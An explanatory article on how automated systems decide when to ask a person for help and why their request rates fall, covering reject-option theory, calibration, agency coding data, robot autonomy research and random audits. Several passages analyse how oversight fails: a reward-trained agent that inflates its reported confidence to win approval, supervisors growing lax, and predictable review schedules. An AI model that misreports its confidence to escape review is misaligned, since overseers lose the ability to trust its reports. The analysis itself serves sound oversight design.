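# Autonomous systems that learn from human help and come to ask for less of it

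## How a system decides when to ask a person, and why it comes to ask less

Many automated systems rate their own confidence in each case, act alone when the rating is high, and hand the remaining cases to a person. Engineers call these human-in-the-loop systems. In many of them, the person's answers also become training data, so the system grows more confident about similar cases and asks for help with fewer of them. Post offices and statistical agencies have used versions of this arrangement for years, and it now appears in robots, robotaxis and software agents that run on language models. Requests for help can fall because a system has become more competent or only because it has become more confident, and counting the requests isn't enough to tell which has happened.

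### Once round the loop

A company has to assign each invoice it receives to a vendor, an account in its general ledger and often a building. Clerks used to do this by hand. Software can now propose these assignments, and a clerk only has to check some of them.

Suppose a system reads a water bill, proposes codes for it and attaches a confidence score of 0.98, its estimate of the chance that these codes are right. The system asks a person when the score is below a threshold, here 0.95, so it enters the water bill in the books without asking. The next bill, from a contractor who worked on two buildings, scores only 0.70, so the system sends it to a clerk. This is a request, a call for human help that the system starts itself. When a person steps in unasked to correct the system or take over from it, that is an intervention. The clerk changes the building code. The firm stores the bill with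 its corrected codes as a supervised hard case, a case that a person handled or corrected and that is then used for training, and the model adjusts to it at the next retraining. When the same contractor bills again a month later, the score may be 0.96, and the system enters the bill without asking. Its request rate, the share of cases in which it asks, has then gone down.

PredictAP, a firm whose software codes invoices, runs a similar loop. According to *Learning from Accountants* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works with the firm, the software sends invoices to reviewers based on separate confidence scores for vendor, property and ledger account, and the firm retrains its models every day on customers' corrections. Each correction shows both that the first answer was wrong and what the clerk would put in its place. The models must learn fast enough that clerks don't have to keep fixing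 the same mistake, but not so fast that they copy a clerk's slip. The essay predicts that the share of invoices needing serious human work will shrink over time, but gives no figures for how far it has shrunk.

### The price of asking

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out where to set the threshold in a 1957 paper on machines that read printed numerals on checks and other business documents. Chow let the machine reject a character instead of naming it, and leave it for special handling, such as a second scan or a manual inspection. He returned to the problem at IBM in a 1970 paper, and *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the family of methods with a reject option back to the 1957 paper.

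The argument needs two prices. Let L be the cost of an error and c the cost of asking, and assume for the moment that the person is always right. Let p be the probability that the system's proposed answer is right. Acting alone then costs L with probability 1 − p, or (1 − p)L on average, while asking costs c every time. The system should act alone when

(1 − p)L < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c/L.

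If a miscoded invoice costs the firm $100 to trace and repair and a clerk's review costs $5, the system should ask for review when the chance that it has coded the invoice correctly is below 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. At 0.97, the expected cost of an error is $3, so acting without review is cheaper. At 0.90, the expected cost rises to $10, which is more than the review costs.

Raising the cost of asking lowers the threshold. If a review costs $10, the threshold drops to 0.90, and at $20 it drops to 0.80. Once a review costs as much as an error, the system should never ask. More expensive errors raise the threshold. With errors at $500 and reviews at $5, it is 0.99. Chow's 1957 formula is slightly more general because it also allows a cost for correct answers. When that cost is zero, the formula becomes 1 − c/L. Microsoft gives similar but looser advice for its document-reading software. It recommends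 aiming for an estimated accuracy of 80% or higher, and close to 100% for financial or medical records, though these figures apply to a whole model and not to the score of a single case.

The threshold is the lowest probability of being correct at which the system will act alone, so its average accuracy on the cases it handles alone is higher. If the probabilities are accurate, a system with a threshold of 0.95 will err in at most 5% of those cases, and usually in far fewer, because many of them score well above 0.95. Many requests for help will also look unnecessary afterwards. For example, the system sends an invoice that scores 0.94 to the clerk, even though it would have coded 94 out of 100 such invoices correctly.

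Chow's 1970 paper also shows that an operator could calculate how many errors a machine makes by counting only the cases it rejects, provided the probabilities it assigns are accurate. The operator first sends every case to people, then lowers the threshold in small steps. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.94 releases cases that have between a 5% and a 6% chance of being wrong. Multiplying the number of cases released at each step by their chance of being wrong, then adding the results, gives the number of errors. Chow recommended the method because rejections are easy to count, while finding errors takes expensive human inspection. The method would also show, without that expense, whether a system that asks less has become more competent.

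The person can also be wrong. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics codes employers' short accounts of workplace injuries by occupation, type of injury and other standard categories. When the bureau asked regional experts to code a random sample of 1,000 accounts, pairs of experts agreed on average only 70.4% of the time, as Measure (2017) reports in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*. If the person errs with probability e, the expected cost of asking is c + eL, and the threshold falls to 1 − c/L − e. If the clerk is wrong in 2% of cases, the invoice threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.93.

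The bureau found its own threshold by trial. Measure, in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, describes the procedure: take every threshold from 0 to 100%, use the machine's code above it and the human's code below it, compare the result with codes that a panel of experts had settled, and look for the threshold that gives the best overall quality. This leaves out the cost of asking, and with c at zero the formula reduces to 1 − e. In other words, let the machine answer whenever it is likelier than the person to be right. On occupation codes that was not a high bar, because the bureau's ordinary manual process matched the experts 68.3% of the time and the machine 74.3%. (A single e is a simplification here too. People presumably err more on the hard cases, and those are the ones they get.)

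### Calibration

The discussion so far has treated the confidence score as p, the true probability. This is safe when the scores are calibrated, which means that confidence matches accuracy at every score. For example, nine in ten cases scored 0.9 are right. The table compares two imaginary systems, each with 1,000 cases at each score.

| Confidence score | Right answers, calibrated system | Right answers, overconfident system |
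| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 990 | 950 |
| 0.95 | 950 | 880 |
| 0.90 | 900 | 800 |
| 0.70 | 700 | 550 |

The overconfident system gets 120 of its 1,000 cases at 0.95 confidence wrong, so acting on each case costs the firm an expected $12, while asking would cost $5. The system acts on them anyway because the threshold is just under 0.95. The 120 mistakes are confident errors, which are mistakes made above the threshold, where the system doesn't ask for help. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* makes the general point that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer as a partial remedy.

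A system can choose correctly between acting and asking without being fully calibrated, as long as it puts each case on the right side of the threshold. If an error is five times as bad as asking, the threshold is 0.8, and the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. The exact values do matter when using Chow's shortcut to infer the errors from the requests.

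A well-calibrated score can also be useless for deciding when to ask. A system that codes 80% of invoices correctly and scores every one of them 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help it choose which invoices to send to the clerk. Calibration can also hide poor performance on one kind of invoice. *Learning from Accountants* explains a 90% score as meaning that nine in ten "comparable" cases would come out right, but says that nobody has a good definition of comparable, since invoices differ in so many ways. Suppose 1,000 invoices score 0.90, of which 800 are utility bills and 200 are legal bills. If the system is right on 780 of the utility bills and 120 of the legal bills, its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches the score, but its accuracy on legal bills is only 60%.

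### Why the request rate falls

At least three things can lower a request rate, and only one of them is learning.

When a model learns from hard cases that people have labeled, its confidence scores on similar cases rise, and more of them clear the same threshold. The injury survey is a fairly clear example. In 2020 the Bureau of Labor Statistics sent every account that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders, because these cases were new and numerous, and the share of occupation codes assigned by machine fell from 90% to 65%. The bureau then added those cases to the training data. For 2021 and 2022 the machine assigned about 92% of all codes, according to the bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*. It is hard to tell how much the added cases helped, because the bureau also moved to a newer kind of neural network in 2021. Bureau staff caught the new cases with a simple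 keyword rule, so the system did not have to rely on its confidence score to find them.

More training does not remove every reason to ask for help. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two grounds for declining to answer: the case is unlike anything in the training data, or the case is ambiguous. More examples can help with unfamiliar cases, but they often don't help with ambiguous ones, because the input may lack the information needed to decide. Measure gives the example of a worker whose job title reads "firefighter/paramedic". The classification has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics, and no amount of training will reveal which one the worker should get. A calibrated system should keep giving such cases low scores, so its request rate ought to level off above zero.

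The request rate also falls when somebody lowers the threshold. The US Census Bureau assigns industry and occupation codes to more than two million written answers a year. Its older software sent an answer to clerks if the score for either code fell below about 0.88. In late 2025 the bureau introduced a language model trained on the clerks' codes and set the new threshold at 0.82 (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026, *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models*). The share of cases that the software coded entirely by itself rose from 28% to 52%, which spares the clerks about 500,000 cases a year. The published figures do not separate the effect of the better model from that of the lower threshold. The two thresholds are also on different scales, because a score of 0.82 from one model may stand for the same accuracy as 0.88 from another.

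The Census Bureau chose 0.82 because the model's error rate at that threshold was about 6%, the most the bureau allows its clerks. But that 6% is for the whole batch, and if the scores are calibrated, a case right at the threshold has an 18% chance of being wrong. Under the formula for fallible reviewers, accepting such a case makes sense if clerks err 6% of the time and a review costs about 12% as much as an error. That may well be a reasonable ratio, but the slides do not give one.

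Finally, a system may ask for less help because its cases get easier. In the 1990s the US Postal Service's machines could read fewer than half of the addresses on the mail, and people at 55 centers typed in the rest from images. By 2024 the machines could read about 99%, and only one center remained, in Salt Lake City. USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) attributes the closures to much better character recognition and a big decline in handwritten letters. An earlier USPS account, written when 12 centers were left, mentions only the improvements in recognition. Even a machine that had learned nothing in those years would have asked for less help, because more of the mail was printed.

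The same cause can also reduce automation. When the BLS adopted a new version of its injury codes for 2023, it had to convert its old training data, some of which did not match the new codes neatly, and the automatic share of all codes fell to 81%. Managers' choices also affect the figures. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) reports that the bureau first used its software only to review codes, then gradually widened its use. The yearly table in the bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) shows that the automatic share of occupation codes rose from 26% in 2014 to 90% in 2019, while the other kinds of code started at zero and were added one after another. A chart of total automation over those years would therefore combine the effects of better models and of using the software for more kinds of code.

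People sometimes say that a system's "thresholds rise" as it learns, meaning that a case has to be harder before the system asks. This can be confusing because the threshold on the confidence score may not have changed, and anyone who changed it to get fewer requests lowered it. Chow's 1970 paper adds to the confusion because its "rejection threshold" is the highest tolerable chance of error, which is 0.05 in the invoice example. When that threshold rises, the machine rejects fewer cases and makes more errors.

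### The healthy case in numbers

The firm with $5 reviews, $100 errors and a threshold of 0.95 receives 10,000 invoices a month. At first the system sends 2,000 to clerks, who are always right, and handles 8,000 alone with an error rate of 1%. After some months of training, it sends only 500. It now handles the other 1,500 alone too, and its error rate is 1% both on these and on the original 8,000.

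| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoices sent to clerks | 2,000 | 500 |
| Invoices handled alone | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Errors | 80 | 95 |
| Cost of reviews | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Cost of errors | $8,000 | $9,500 |
| Total cost | $18,000 | $12,000 |

Errors increase even though nothing has gone wrong. Clerks used to code those 1,500 invoices perfectly, and the system now gets 15 of them wrong. Those errors cost the firm $1,500, but it saves $7,500 in reviews, for a net gain of $6,000 a month. The firm would break even if 5% of the released invoices were wrong, which is one minus the threshold.

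Suppose the firm had instead skipped the training and lowered the threshold until only 500 invoices went to clerks. The 1,500 released invoices would all have scored below 0.95, so with calibrated scores at least 5% of them would be wrong. Those 75 or more errors would cost at least $7,500, enough to cancel the whole saving. The request rate falls from 20% to 5% either way. To tell the two months apart, the firm needs the error rate among the 1,500 invoices that clerks no longer see. It cannot get that rate from the system's own scores, because they can be wrong on invoices nobody checks.

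Some agencies report both numbers. The BLS also codes the purchases that households write down in spending diaries, which is close to invoice coding. For example, it has to file both "khakis" and "cargo shorts" under pants and shorts. Simple text matching handles about half of the entries. Of the entries that go to a learned model, the bureau expects to flag 10 to 20% for human review. Its *Autocoding open-ended text into item codes in the Consumer Expenditure Diary Survey* (2026) reports that the number of misclassified items did not increase.

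## The view that autonomy should grow with measured confidence

Some robotics researchers would let a system act alone wherever measurements give good grounds for confidence, and let it do more alone as people teach it. Their main argument is that people don't have time to watch every action, and a system that can detect its own uncertainty can direct their attention to the cases that need it. Two designs make this view specific enough to test. In the first, a learner copies a human teacher and scores its own confidence in each action. In the second, a robot learns to predict when its supervisor will object and uses the prediction to choose its level of supervision.

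### A learner that asks its teacher

Chernova and Veloso, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the first design in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014; originally published in a journal in 2009). The learner represents its situation as a few numbers, such as its lane and the distances to nearby cars, and picks from a short list of actions. A classifier trained on the teacher's demonstrations takes those numbers and returns an action with a confidence score.

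After each action, the learner acts alone again only if its confidence score is above the threshold and the situation is close enough to one the teacher has demonstrated. Otherwise, it stops and asks the teacher what to do. It adds the teacher's answer to its training data, retrains, recalculates its thresholds and then carries out the action the teacher chose. The confidence threshold starts at infinity, so at first the teacher makes every decision.

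The two tests match the two reasons for declining to answer, ambiguity and unfamiliarity, that Hendrickx and colleagues distinguished. The confidence test is for ambiguity. A classifier draws boundaries between situations that call for different actions, and the learner calculates a threshold for each boundary. It trains the classifier on some of the demonstrations and tests it on the rest, for which the right actions are also known. The threshold for a boundary is the mean confidence score of the held-out points that the boundary misclassified. For example, if it misclassified three points, with scores of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80, the threshold is 0.65, and the learner asks for help whenever this boundary gives a score of 0.65 or less.

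Separate thresholds prevent many unnecessary requests. In one of Chernova and Veloso's examples, the classifier gets every point right, yet a single fixed threshold marks 28% of the points as uncertain. But unlike Chow's formula, their rule doesn't consider how harmful an error is or how burdensome a request is. It also lets some known mistakes through. The point that scored 0.80 was wrong, and a new case just like it would clear the threshold of 0.65. Because the threshold is the mean score of the mistakes, at least one mistake lies above it unless they all have the same score. Chernova and Veloso use the mean so that the threshold doesn't fit noisy data too closely, and they suggest a value based on the maximum for anyone who wants more caution.

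If a boundary makes no mistakes on the held-out points, its threshold is 0, which effectively switches off its confidence test and leaves only the distance test. But a clean record on a small sample is weak evidence, because a boundary that is wrong in 5% of cases will make no mistakes on 20 held-out points about 36% of the time. Other methods account for sample size and prove a limit on the error rate. In one demonstration with a common type of classifier, two of the three thresholds were 0 and the third was 0.012. The classifier left 1.0% of the points for the teacher and got 0.4% wrong without asking.

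The distance test is for unfamiliar situations, where a confidence score can be badly misleading. If the demonstrations form a ring, for example, many classifiers give their highest confidence score to the centre, where the teacher has never demonstrated anything. A bell-shaped model does this because it peaks at the average of the points, and the average of a ring is its centre.

The learner measures the distance from the current situation to the most similar demonstration, and asks for help if it is more than three times the average distance between a demonstration and its nearest neighbour. If 60 demonstrations are spaced evenly around a circle with a radius of 10, neighbours are about 1.05 apart and the limit is about 3.1. The centre is 10 away from every demonstration, so the learner asks for help there. With only 12 demonstrations, neighbours are about 5.2 apart and the limit rises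 to about 15.5, so the learner acts at the centre on its misplaced confidence. The test is weakest when demonstrations are sparse, which is also when the learner has learned least.

### Five ways to teach a simulated driver

Chernova and Veloso tested the design on a simulated highway. The learner's car travels at a constant 60 mph and has to steer around slower cars. At each step it can keep its lane or move one lane left or right, including onto the shoulders. All five teaching methods began with the same 300 demonstrations, about a minute of the teacher's driving. After every further 100 demonstrations, the learner drove for 1,000 time steps on a stretch of road it had not trained on, and the researchers measured the share of time steps in which it was touching another car. The teacher scored 0% on this measure, while a car that never left the middle lane would score 30%.

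| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations | Time steps in collision | Training ended when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The teacher, trying to anticipate what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% | the teacher saw no more improvement |
| The learner, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% | the learner stopped asking |
| The learner, with adjustable thresholds | 504 | 1.9% | the learner stopped asking |
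| The teacher, correcting mistakes after they happened | 547 | 0% | the teacher had nothing left to correct |
| Both, with adjustable thresholds and corrections | 703 | 0% | requests and collisions had both stopped |

The comparison between the first and third rows is the best evidence for the view. When the learner decided when to ask for demonstrations, it used fewer than half as many as when the teacher chose them, and it drove better. Chernova and Veloso attribute this to differences in perception and representation. The teacher sees the road, while the learner works from four noisy numbers, so a situation that looks clear to the teacher may be ambiguous to the learner. With adjustable thresholds, the learner also needed half as many demonstrations and had half as many collisions as with the best fixed threshold the researchers could find by hand.

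But in both runs where the learner alone decided when to ask, it stopped asking while it was still hitting other cars. With the fixed threshold, it was touching another car in 38 of the 1,000 time steps, mostly because it merged too close and touched the other car's bumper. The learner was confident when it made these errors, so it got no new demonstrations that might have fixed them. The request rate also fell to zero in the combined run, which ended without collisions, so nobody could have identified the good driver from the requests alone.

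In the combined run, the learner's own requests supplied 83% of all demonstrations, most of them in the first few minutes. By the final 100 demonstrations, the learner's confidence was so high that it rarely asked for help, and 73% of those demonstrations were corrections the teacher made without being asked.

Letting the learner ask for demonstrations reduced collisions during training. The learner that could ask had 188 collisions before it stopped colliding, compared with 278 for the learner that could only be corrected. Corrections alone also eliminated collisions eventually, and with 156 fewer demonstrations, so asking is worthwhile if avoiding a collision matters more than giving about 1.7 extra demonstrations. Correcting a car after the fact also takes constant attention, and the researchers had to slow the simulator from five frames a second to two so that the teacher could do it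 accurately.

This creates a practical problem for the view. Chernova and Veloso also used the design to let one person teach several robots at once, since an unsure robot stops and waits for the teacher. But in the driving experiment, someone also had to watch for mistakes made with confidence, and a teacher who goes only to robots that have stopped will not see those mistakes.

A request for help doesn't always mean the robot is incompetent. If a robot meets an obstacle in an open space, it can pass on the left or the right, and a human teacher will pick a side more or less at random. The demonstrations then conflict, so the robot's confidence stays low and it keeps asking, even though either side would do. The researchers later extended the algorithm to recognise such cases.

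The experiment is small. One of the paper's two authors did all the teaching. The paper gives a single learning curve for each method, so a gap like that between 504 and 547 demonstrations may be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for why every method without corrections ended with collisions and both methods with corrections ended with none.

### Predicting what the supervisor will allow

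The learner in the driving experiment estimated whether its action was right. The robot in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates the chance that a supervisor will object. It already knows how to plan a route or open a door, and it learns how much human involvement each action should have.

Each action has one of four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person does the job. Under verified autonomy, the system proposes an action and waits for approval. Under supervised autonomy, it acts while a person watches, ready to override it. At the highest, it acts with nobody involved. An autonomy profile lists the levels the system may use for each action in each situation. A feedback profile holds the system's current estimate of how likely the person is to approve, refuse or override. The system then looks for the plan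 with the lowest total cost, which includes the person's time.

A longer account, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, gives costs for a simulated self-driving car:

| Level | The person's part | Cost to the person | Penalty if the person objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No autonomy | drives | 10 | none |
| Verified | approves or refuses beforehand | 2 | 3 |
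| Supervised | watches and can override | 1 | 10 |
| Unsupervised | none | 0 | none |

Let x be the chance that the person objects. Ignoring the penalties for the manoeuvre itself and for whatever follows a refusal, the expected penalty is 2 + 3x for verified autonomy and 1 + 10x for supervised autonomy. The two are equal when x is one in seven, or about 14%. The car should ask first if objections are more common than that, and go ahead under supervision if they are rarer. Unsupervised driving requires nothing from the person and draws no objections, so on these penalties alone the car will choose it wherever it has permission.

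The car gets permission through what the researchers call gated exploration. Suppose it has been overtaking parked trucks under supervision, and nobody has overridden it in clear weather and light traffic. If it calculates that the next level of autonomy would be more efficient, it asks the person for permission to use that level in those conditions. If the person agrees, the system adds the level to the ones it may use there, so it can never give itself more autonomy than a person has granted. However, the formal rule has no step for removing a level.

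Basich and colleagues define a system's competence, for a given action in a given situation, as the level of autonomy that would be cheapest if the system knew exactly how the person responds. In symbols,

χ(s, a) = the level l that minimises q(s, (a, l); λᴴ),

where s is the situation, a the action, λᴴ the person's true pattern of feedback, and q the expected cost of acting at level l and planning as well as possible afterwards. A system that works at its competence everywhere is "level-optimal".

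In simulation, systems reached this point quickly. Basich and colleagues had a delivery robot repeat one errand across a campus with crosswalks and doors. The table shows the share of its actions at each level of autonomy.

| Errand | No autonomy | Verified | Supervised | Unsupervised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| 25th | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
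| 100th | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| 150th | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

The robot needed about 275 pieces of feedback to become almost fully level-optimal in the places its route could take it. It stopped asking for approval but still handed one action in eight to a person. With random errands, it needed about 375 pieces, and by the 450th it was close to level-optimal across the whole campus.

The self-driving car in the later simulation also needed less help, but partly because it routed around difficult areas. On a map based on the streets around Amherst, Massachusetts, it had changed its routes after 100 trips to avoid the town centre and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads made objections likely. This was a sensible way to save a supervisor's time, but it didn't make the car any better at the hard cases.

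### What the convergence proof needs

Basich and colleagues also prove that a competence-aware system will eventually become level-optimal. The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Every time the system takes a certain action in a certain situation, the person's response is an independent draw from a distribution that never changes.
2. By the law of large numbers, the system's estimates of those responses approach the true frequencies, as long as it keeps meeting every combination of situation and action.
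3. Once the estimates are good enough, further feedback has almost no chance of changing which level looks cheapest.
4. Gated exploration always has some chance of trying a neighbouring level. If a chain of levels that the person would permit leads from the starting level to the best one, the system will sooner or later get there.
5. It then stops exploring and picks the cheapest level in every situation.

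The argument is sound if its conditions hold, but its conclusion is about agreement with the supervisor. Basich and colleagues write that the system, by the definition above, is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". A nervous supervisor who overrides good driving therefore lowers the car's competence, and one who approves everything raises it. The related guarantee of "level-safety" likewise ensures only that the system never uses a level the person would forbid, which protects against accidents only if the person forbids the right things.

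Defining competence this way lets the robot respect limits based on a person's knowledge, even when it doesn't understand them. The person may know about black ice that the robot's sensors cannot detect, or about a law or custom that nobody has programmed into it. Designers also don't have to pick an arbitrary score at which a system counts as competent.

This view shifts the burden of proof. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) assume that the supervisor understands the system well enough to stop any action it can't perform, and they acknowledge that this may fail in practice. If the assumption holds, a lack of objections is good evidence of ability, but otherwise the system may be learning what its supervisor fails to notice.

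People also object for reasons that have nothing to do with ability. In one of the researchers' examples, a self-driving car waits safely behind a parked truck while traffic builds up behind it, and its embarrassed driver takes over. If the car's model doesn't include the queue, the driver's feedback will look random. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* describes a system that looks for situations in which it can't predict the person's response, searches its unused sensor data for a feature that would explain the difference, and adds it to the model. In a simulation, the robot at first ignored the weight of doors and the visibility at crosswalks. On a repeated errand, the unimproved robot was level-optimal in fewer than 40% of the situations it had visited, and the improved robot's share was more than 40 percentage points higher. Because the method relies on unexplained differences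 in people's feedback, it can't find a danger that the supervisor also overlooks.

### When the feedback changes

The first step of the proof, that a person's feedback follows a fixed distribution, is the most open to doubt. Basich and colleagues concede that it may not be realistic at the start, when supervisors are still getting to know the system, but they expect the feedback to settle as long as the system's basic abilities stay the same. That is a fair defence of their own design, in which those abilities don't change. It is weaker for a system that retrains on every correction, because its supervisors have to keep learning what it can do.

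The researchers tested one simulated supervisor whose reliability changed, giving the right feedback 60% of the time on the first trip and improving by ten percentage points a trip. The car still became level-optimal, about as fast as with a supervisor who was 90% consistent throughout. But the changing supervisor was perfect after four trips and stayed that way, so the test covers a short period of improvement and no decline.

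Real supervisors vary more than this. The same researchers had override records from two safety drivers in a prototype vehicle, and the two drivers had reacted to different things. One feature of the situation was negatively correlated with one kind of override for the first driver (−0.15) and positively correlated with it for the second (0.26). These correlations are weak and come from a preliminary analysis, but if they are right, the distribution of feedback can change whenever a different driver takes over.

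One person's response to the robot can also change over time. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), 11 students supervised a simulated robot that collected groceries, while also keeping a cursor on a moving ball. After each of 60 trials, they rated their trust in the robot on an 11-point scale. The ratings averaged 7.4 after the robot succeeded alone, 7.0 after it asked for help and 6.6 after it failed. The researchers then fitted a model of when people step in. In the model, a student who is doing well at the ball task has about a 10% chance of interrupting a difficult grab when trust is 7.4, and about a 15% chance when it is 5. The person's response to the same action therefore depends on what happened earlier, which the proof doesn't allow for.

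Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the command in one of these requests with a clearly dangerous one. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing such requests with an automatic check, and the setting was artificial. Still, the drop is large, and differences in how dangerous the commands were do not explain it.

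A competence-aware system would respond to that drop by no longer asking for approval first. With the costs in the table above, it should ask first when the chance of an objection is over 14%. It would therefore ask before running the dangerous command at 17%, but run it under supervision at 5%, because by its own definition its competence had gone up. The costs come from a driving simulation and the refusals from a coding study, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. It would work the same way with any costs that put the threshold between 5% and 17%.

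Feedback can also keep changing for a long time. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of the same coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may well be right, and it would be good news for oversight. But the shift is still a problem for a system that learns from feedback, because approvals and interruptions mean something different after 750 sessions than after ten.

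### Records and rewards

A more recent proposal keeps the idea of earned autonomy but adds checks. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) gives an AI agent a separate rank for each skill. At the first working rank, a person reviews every output before it takes effect. At the next, a person approves outputs before they affect anything outside the system, and at the top rank people step in only for exceptions. The agent's record is its correction rate,

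ρ(W) = (number of outputs in window W that a person had to correct) / (number of outputs in W),

which is calculated over separate, non-overlapping batches of consecutive outputs. Promotion also needs explicit authorisation from a person, and where a validated way of scoring quality exists, enough of the outputs must pass that too. The second check matters because a correction rate falls when the agent improves and also when its reviewers stop looking carefully, a danger that the proposal itself raises. A quality score that doesn't depend on those reviewers could tell the two apart.

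Another difficulty arises when the confidence score comes from an agent trained with rewards. Chernova and Veloso's learner was trained only to copy its teacher, so it gained nothing by appearing confident. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) models an agent that earns one reward for reporting its confidence accurately and another for completing tasks, which it can do only if the report wins approval. Suppose that approval requires a report of at least 0.95, that a completed task is worth 1, and that the penalty for a wrong report is five times the square of the error. An agent whose true chance of success is 0.88 gets nothing if it reports 0.88. If it reports 0.95, it loses about 0.02 (5 × 0.07²) and gains 1. Training on these rewards would teach it to report 0.95, so its request rate would fall while its chance of success stayed at 0.88.

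## The view that predicted human judgement can replace most consultation

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a scheme in which a system predicts what a person would say about each decision and acts on the prediction, while real people review a tiny random sample. Because the sample is random, the system gains nothing by overstating its confidence. On this view, a system can usually work out what a careful person would want without asking, as long as it keeps getting some real answers to learn from.

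*Human in counterfactual loop*, an Arbital essay by Christiano, starts from three familiar arrangements. A fully autonomous system runs without supervision. A system with a human in the loop does what a person tells it to do. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. Christiano adds a fourth, the human in the counterfactual loop, in which the system nearly always acts without asking and does what a person would have told it to do if it had asked.

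### The coin and the prediction

Whenever the system needs human feedback, it predicts what a person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. It consults someone in only a random fraction of cases, 0.001% in Christiano's example. That person receives the relevant context and gives a real answer, perhaps long after the decision.

Christiano wants a person involved because designers can't list everything they care about. A trading program might follow the rule of buying any asset whose price is expected to be higher tomorrow. The rule fails if someone freezes the asset, or if the purchase is unethical or illegal. A program that can predict people's objections may detect such problems even though nobody wrote a rule about them.

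Suppose the program makes a million decisions a day. A person who spent one second on each would need about 278 hours. The coin picks only about ten a day, so a person can spend an hour on each. The program then learns to predict a considered answer instead of a snap one, and it can still act within seconds because it doesn't wait for the person to finish. Christiano points out that the "person" could be a committee or, in the extreme case, a whole electorate.

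The program is fast because it doesn't wait for the person, but this means the person can't stop any action. In the designs of the previous section, the program waits for an answer after asking for one. Here it acts on its own prediction, so a disastrous trade goes through even if the coin picks it for review. The person's real answer can only improve later predictions.

### Why the coin must be unpredictable

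Suppose a person reviewed the program's trades only on weekdays. Training would correct only its weekday predictions, so a good record in the reviews would not be evidence that its weekend predictions were accurate. The same problem arises with any review schedule the program can foresee.

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also by Christiano, compares the coin with the usual method of collecting labelled examples, training a system on them and then deploying it. The deployed system may meet different kinds of cases from those it was trained on (distribution shift), or rely on a pattern that held in the training examples by accident. If the coin picks cases for labelling after the system has decided them, and the system can't predict the coin, then it can't notice any difference between the cases people check and the rest. Christiano thinks such strictness will usually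 be overkill, and he doubts that anyone will need a cryptographic random number generator. He cares about the strict version because it suggests that these problems needn't defeat supervised learning even in very powerful systems.

The guarantee is about the average error rate. If the system is right in 99% of a large random sample, it is right in about 99% of the other cases too. But if each action has a 0.001% chance of review, the system will on average take about 100,000 bad actions for every one that a person reviews. That may be tolerable for slightly overpriced trades, but not for catastrophic actions. The number of random reviews needed depends on how rare and how harmful the mistakes are.

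The people who answer must also be independent of the system. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) adds that they shouldn't see the prediction before they answer, because it could influence them. A clerk who sees a proposed invoice code may accept it, and the system would then treat its own suggestion as confirmed.

### Chance and confidence pick different cases

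A random audit is human review of cases picked by chance, whatever the system's confidence. At the invoice firm, after the months of training, clerks see only the 500 low-scoring invoices each month, and the system makes 95 confident errors on the other 9,500. Suppose the firm used the same amount of clerks' time to review invoices picked at random, each with a 5% chance.

| | Review below the threshold | Review by a 5% coin |
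| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-scoring invoices reviewed | 500 of 500 | about 25 of 500 |
| High-scoring invoices reviewed | 0 of 9,500 | about 475 of 9,500 |
| Confident errors found | 0 of 95 | about 5 of 95 |

Choosing invoices for review by coin flip is a poor way to prevent errors. About 475 low-scoring invoices would go into the books unreviewed, and if the system codes 70% of them correctly, more than 140 would be wrong. But finding about five errors in 475 high-scoring invoices would give the firm an estimate it lacked of the error rate on invoices that clerks no longer see, about 1%. A firm could use both methods, with clerks spending most of their time on low-scoring invoices and a little on random audits.

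Referring some decisions to a person at random matters for learning as well as measurement. Chernova and Veloso's simulated driver stopped asking for help while it was still hitting other cars. If it had referred a random 5% of its decisions to its teacher, the teacher would have continued to see about one in 20 of those mistakes.

Christiano's 0.001% chance of consulting a human is meant for systems that make far more decisions than an invoice firm does. At that rate, the firm would consult a clerk about once every ten months.

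### Why consultation never falls to zero

One of Christiano's two reasons for consulting people at least occasionally is to keep them in practice, since someone consulted once a century may have forgotten what the job is. He regards this as a weak requirement because it applies to each person rather than each machine. One person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day.

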